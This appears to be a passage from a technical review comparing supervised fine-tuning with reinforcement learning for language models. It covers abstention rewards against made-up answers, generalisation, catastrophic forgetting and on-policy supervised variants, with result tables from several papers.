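Scoring the generator's own answers can teach it to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-c$ and "I don't know" earns 0. If the generator is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - c(1 - p)$ on average, so it should abstain when

$$p < \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

With a penalty of $c = 1$ for a wrong answer, the generator should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $c = 3$ only if it is more than 75% likely. Many experiments on checkable tasks set $c = 0$, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the generator has no reason to abstain. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages made-up answers only if the developer chooses suitable rewards. Goldberg suggests a high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, and warns that the balance is hard to get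 right.

Goldberg writes that the argument provably holds, but he offers no experiments, and several of its premises are doubtful. He says that supervised training can't teach well-judged abstention because nobody knows what the generator knows. But a developer can find out quite a lot by asking:

1. The generator answers each of a set of factual questions 20 times.
2. A program compares its answers with the known ones.
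3. If at least half are right, one of the correct answers becomes the target. Otherwise the target is "I don't know".
4. SFT trains the generator on these targets.

The targets now depend on the generator's knowledge, and the loss is ordinary SFT. The method could still fail if the generator can't recognise its own ignorance on new questions, but then reinforcement learning would fail too. The developer would need to repeat the test as training changes the generator. Goldberg might not see this as a counterexample, because he counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. On that definition, his argument supports checking the generator's own answers but doesn't establish which loss to use.

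The argument also assumes that made-up answers get bad scores, which depends on whether raters notice them. Suppose the generator's guesses are right 10% of the time and raters catch a fraction $d$ of the wrong ones. If the penalty $c$ is 1 and an undetected invention scores 1, the same as a correct answer, guessing scores an average of $0.1 + 0.9(1 - d) - 0.9d = 1 - 1.8d$. Guessing then beats abstaining unless raters catch more than about 56% of inventions. Raising the penalty to $c = 3$ lowers this threshold to 28%, but it also makes the generator withhold answers that are probably right. Liu, Zeng and colleagues got a clearly better reward model from annotators with a search engine and guidelines than from annotators without them, so unaided raters probably miss a lot. Goldberg proposes avoiding the problem by having a model compare each answer with a human-written reference, since judging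 whether two texts mean the same thing doesn't require knowing the facts.

The generator also has to write "I don't know" occasionally before reinforcement learning can reward that answer. Goldberg recommends first teaching it the phrase with some supervised fine-tuning, so his remedy uses both methods.

His argument implies that training a small model on a larger one's answers teaches the small model to make up an answer whenever only the larger model has learned the relevant fact. The small model may also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered.

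### What negative feedback adds

Goldberg's second argument comes from learning theory. Demonstrations show only what is right, so a careless or hostile teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples. Suppose a learner is deciding between the rules "always give a name" and "give a name only when sure". If the teacher demonstrates only questions that the learner can answer, both rules fit the demonstrations. A learner that can try its own answers will name somebody at random, hear that this is wrong and drop the first rule. Even a hostile teacher can't prevent this, as long as its replies are truthful.

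Like reinforcement learning, DPO and unlikelihood training use negative feedback to lower the probability of bad text. But whoever builds a fixed dataset chooses its bad examples, which may not include the mistakes that the model being trained makes. The learner in Goldberg's argument benefits from choosing what to test, so that argument also depends on training on the model's own outputs.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

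Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran the best-known comparison. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computation. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Training counted jacks, queens and kings as 10, and the test counted them as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used words like "left" and "slightly right". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city. The scores are percentages of successes, or of correct steps in the tests with new direction words:

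| Task | Change in the test | Before | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text | Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images | Direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images | Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

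PPO improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. But SFT's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to have happened mostly because the model kept writing compass directions when the task no longer accepted them, rather than because it lost navigation skill. PPO's gains on new card values were small and depended on letting the model try again after a program had checked its answer. The gain was about 6 points with ten checks and about 0.5 with one.

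PPO also needed SFT. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. PPO also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The experiment changed the loss and the source of the text at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that the training data causes a similar gap in models that process images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close it.

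Ren and colleagues found that some reported failures of supervised fine-tuning came from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. After one pass, scores outside mathematics had improved little or fallen. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. The training used neither reinforcement learning nor the model's own outputs.

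Good data and a capable model were both necessary. Training the same model on lower-quality solutions cut its programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the reasoning. The successful runs also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so Ren and colleagues describe the generalisation as uneven.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, question whether earlier comparisons gave SFT enough data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did as well at mathematics but worse elsewhere. However, GRPO had seen eight attempts at each problem, so the team enlarged the SFT dataset in stages:

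- With as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, SFT nearly caught up.
- With as many attempts in total, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well as GRPO.
- With the same total, 90% of it from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model, it did better than GRPO.

Surprisingly, adding the wrong solutions helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions still contain correct intermediate steps. Their best result also depended on reinforcement learning, because GRPO had trained the model that wrote most of the data. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through GRPO, but it doesn't show that GRPO was unnecessary.

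The source of the text mattered at every scale tested. With one solution per problem, training on text from the GRPO-trained version of the same model led to better general reasoning than training on text from the larger model. But one result suggests that formatting exaggerates the gap. After SFT on the larger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get about 10%, probably because it had stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

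### Which method forgets less?

Training on a new task can damage old abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld et al. trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying many settings for both SFT and GRPO, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, the model learned the new task and its scores on those benchmarks barely changed. With SFT, it matched GRPO's performance on the new task only when its benchmark scores fell a lot. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

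They then used the science questions to test the effects of the loss and the source of the text separately. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which amounts to SFT on the generator's own correct answers, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which uses negative examples but takes its text from elsewhere, behaved like SFT. So forgetting depended much more on the source of the text than on negative weights.

Their explanation is that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the starting model. In the three-answer example, suppose A (correct and clear) and B (correct but rambling) both count as correct. The generator then gets a perfect score with any mix of A and B. If it writes A 25% of the time and B 75%, its divergence from the starting model is 0.92. The divergence is 1.20 if it always writes B and 2.30 if it always writes A. Shenfeld et al. prove, under some conditions, that policy gradients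 with a reward of 1 or 0 converge to the perfect solution nearest the starting model. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations, so a demonstrator who always writes A moves it toward the farthest of these three solutions.

A toy experiment on recognising handwritten digits supports this. The network had to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit was an acceptable answer for an even one. Divergence from the original network on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.71 for the language models. The team also calculated the set of perfect labels closest to the original network's answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

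Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning on instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where "gain" is the improvement on the new task and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain | drop | REINFORCE: gain | drop | GRPO: gain | drop |
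|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The SFT data consisted of correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO but learned much less, especially in arithmetic. GRPO's advantage weights, some of which are negative, therefore seem to help the model learn the task, while training on its own outputs limits forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO changed little, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

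Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the generator's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the starting model, the generator still forgot a lot. When it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and it learned the task at least as well as with ordinary SFT. So the answers have to come from a fairly recent version of the generator, but they don't need to be regenerated at every step. A smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting in SFT, but the generator learned less.

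Shenfeld et al.'s theory doesn't easily explain why training on the starting model's answers failed. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow exactly the distribution that the theory calls the nearest perfect solution, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. A likely reason is that the generator, trained for several passes on a limited set of answers, learns those particular texts rather than the whole distribution they were sampled from. Chen and colleagues also report that divergence from the starting model didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments.

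Like Lambert, they attribute the result to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. SFT averages over the target's samples, while reinforcement learning averages over the generator's own. In a simulation, they represented old knowledge and a new task as two humps in a distribution. When the generator could form only one hump, SFT kept slightly more of the old one. When it could form two, as a language model presumably can, reinforcement learning moved the spare hump to the new task and left the old one alone, while SFT took some probability from the old hump to cover the new one.

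Neither account explains how training on *correct* answers can produce errors on old questions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same thing, but a teacher may prefer one wording. In the paper's simple linear classifier, SFT and reinforcement learning push the meaning of the answer in the same direction. SFT also raises the score of the teacher's preferred wording, which can then outscore every way of expressing the right answer on other prompts. A reward that doesn't depend on wording doesn't cause this drift if the classifier starts with no preference between wordings. The proof covers only this classifier, with exact gradients, but the mechanism fits the suspiciously low scores that looked like formatting failures.

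### Supervised training on text close to the generator's own

If the source of the training text matters most, a supervised loss on suitable text should get most of the benefit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO and removes the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. It gives a reward of 1 to answers that are both correct and under a length limit, and 0 to the rest. These changes reduce the method to SFT on the model's own short, correct answers.

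Before training with the new method, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote an average of 10,178 tokens per answer over five mathematics benchmarks. Training cut this to 2,186 tokens, and accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The most accurate reinforcement learning method in the comparison reached 59.8% with 4,909 tokens. The new method also needed about half the GPU memory. The task suits it well, though, because the model could already solve the problems and only had to do so in fewer tokens.

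If the generator almost never succeeds, filtering its own answers leaves almost nothing to train on. One alternative is *on-policy distillation*, in which the generator writes an answer and a teacher model's next-token probabilities at every position become the training targets. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher model as the expert, and the model can continue from any flawed beginning as often as needed. The teacher can also be the generator with extra information in its prompt, as in the self-distillation from feedback by Hübotter and colleagues.

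Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, change the data instead. They start from an expert's solution and move it gradually towards the generator's own way of writing:

1. The program cuts the current solution at a random point.
2. The generator, with the expert's solution in its prompt, writes a new ending in its own words.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text the generator would be likely to write *without* seeing the expert's solution.
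4. After many repetitions, ordinary SFT trains the generator on the result.

In theory the process converges to the generator's own distribution restricted to correct answers, which is also what filtering aims for. But it starts from a correct answer, so it doesn't have to wait for the generator to find one. The table shows average accuracy on the new task and on older abilities. The new-task figure for mathematics covers four tests:

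| Training | Chemistry: new | old | Medicine: new | old | Mathematics: new | old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 31.8 | 42.2 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | – | – | 45.7 | 41.4 |
| SFT on resampled solutions | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 42.0 |

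Models trained with SFT on resampled solutions forgot less in all three subjects than models trained with ordinary SFT, although both used the same loss. The solutions also had to suit the model being trained. When Karan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on solutions resampled for a different model, it did much worse than with any of the other methods.

The lead over GRPO in mathematics is less certain. The team tuned the SFT runs but used another paper's default settings for GRPO. Much of the lead also comes from one test, MATH500, where GRPO scored 31.3% despite scoring 45.7% on harder problems from the same source. The low score again looks like a problem with the form of the answers. In medicine, asking the generator to rewrite each expert solution once gave almost the same results as the full procedure, at 45.7% on the new task and 51.2% on the old ones.

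### Do these results apply to human preferences?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. The medical questions are the closest to open-ended writing, but a language model graded those answers for correctness, and nobody was asked which they preferred.

The result about the nearest perfect solution offers much less protection when the reward is a learned score. On a checkable task, the generator has the maximum reward once every answer is correct, and moving further can't increase it. But a reward model nearly always scores one output slightly higher than another. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the generator gets the highest reward only by always writing A, which is the most distant of the three solutions in the example. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues consider the KL penalty unnecessary for checkable rewards but essential with a learned reward model.

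The mechanism that Liang and colleagues propose may not apply to learning from human preferences either. They assume a reward that ignores style, but reward models fitted to human choices often give higher scores to particular formatting, length or tone. Reinforcement learning would then pass on the raters' stylistic preferences much as SFT passes on the teacher's.

Older experiments with human feedback had mixed results. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts. But InstructGPT's scores on several public tests fell during PPO, even though it trained on its own outputs with a KL penalty. Training on a model's own outputs evidently doesn't prevent forgetting by itself when the reward comes from human preferences.

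The multilingual experiment by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott comes closest to isolating the effect of the training text's source in this setting. For EuroLLM-9B, SFT on the model's own best samples avoided the damage that SFT on the dataset's answers had caused, but for aya-3B it did nearly as much damage. All of those samples came from the starting model. Chen and colleagues found that samples of this kind also failed to prevent forgetting, so samples drawn during training might have helped aya-3B more.
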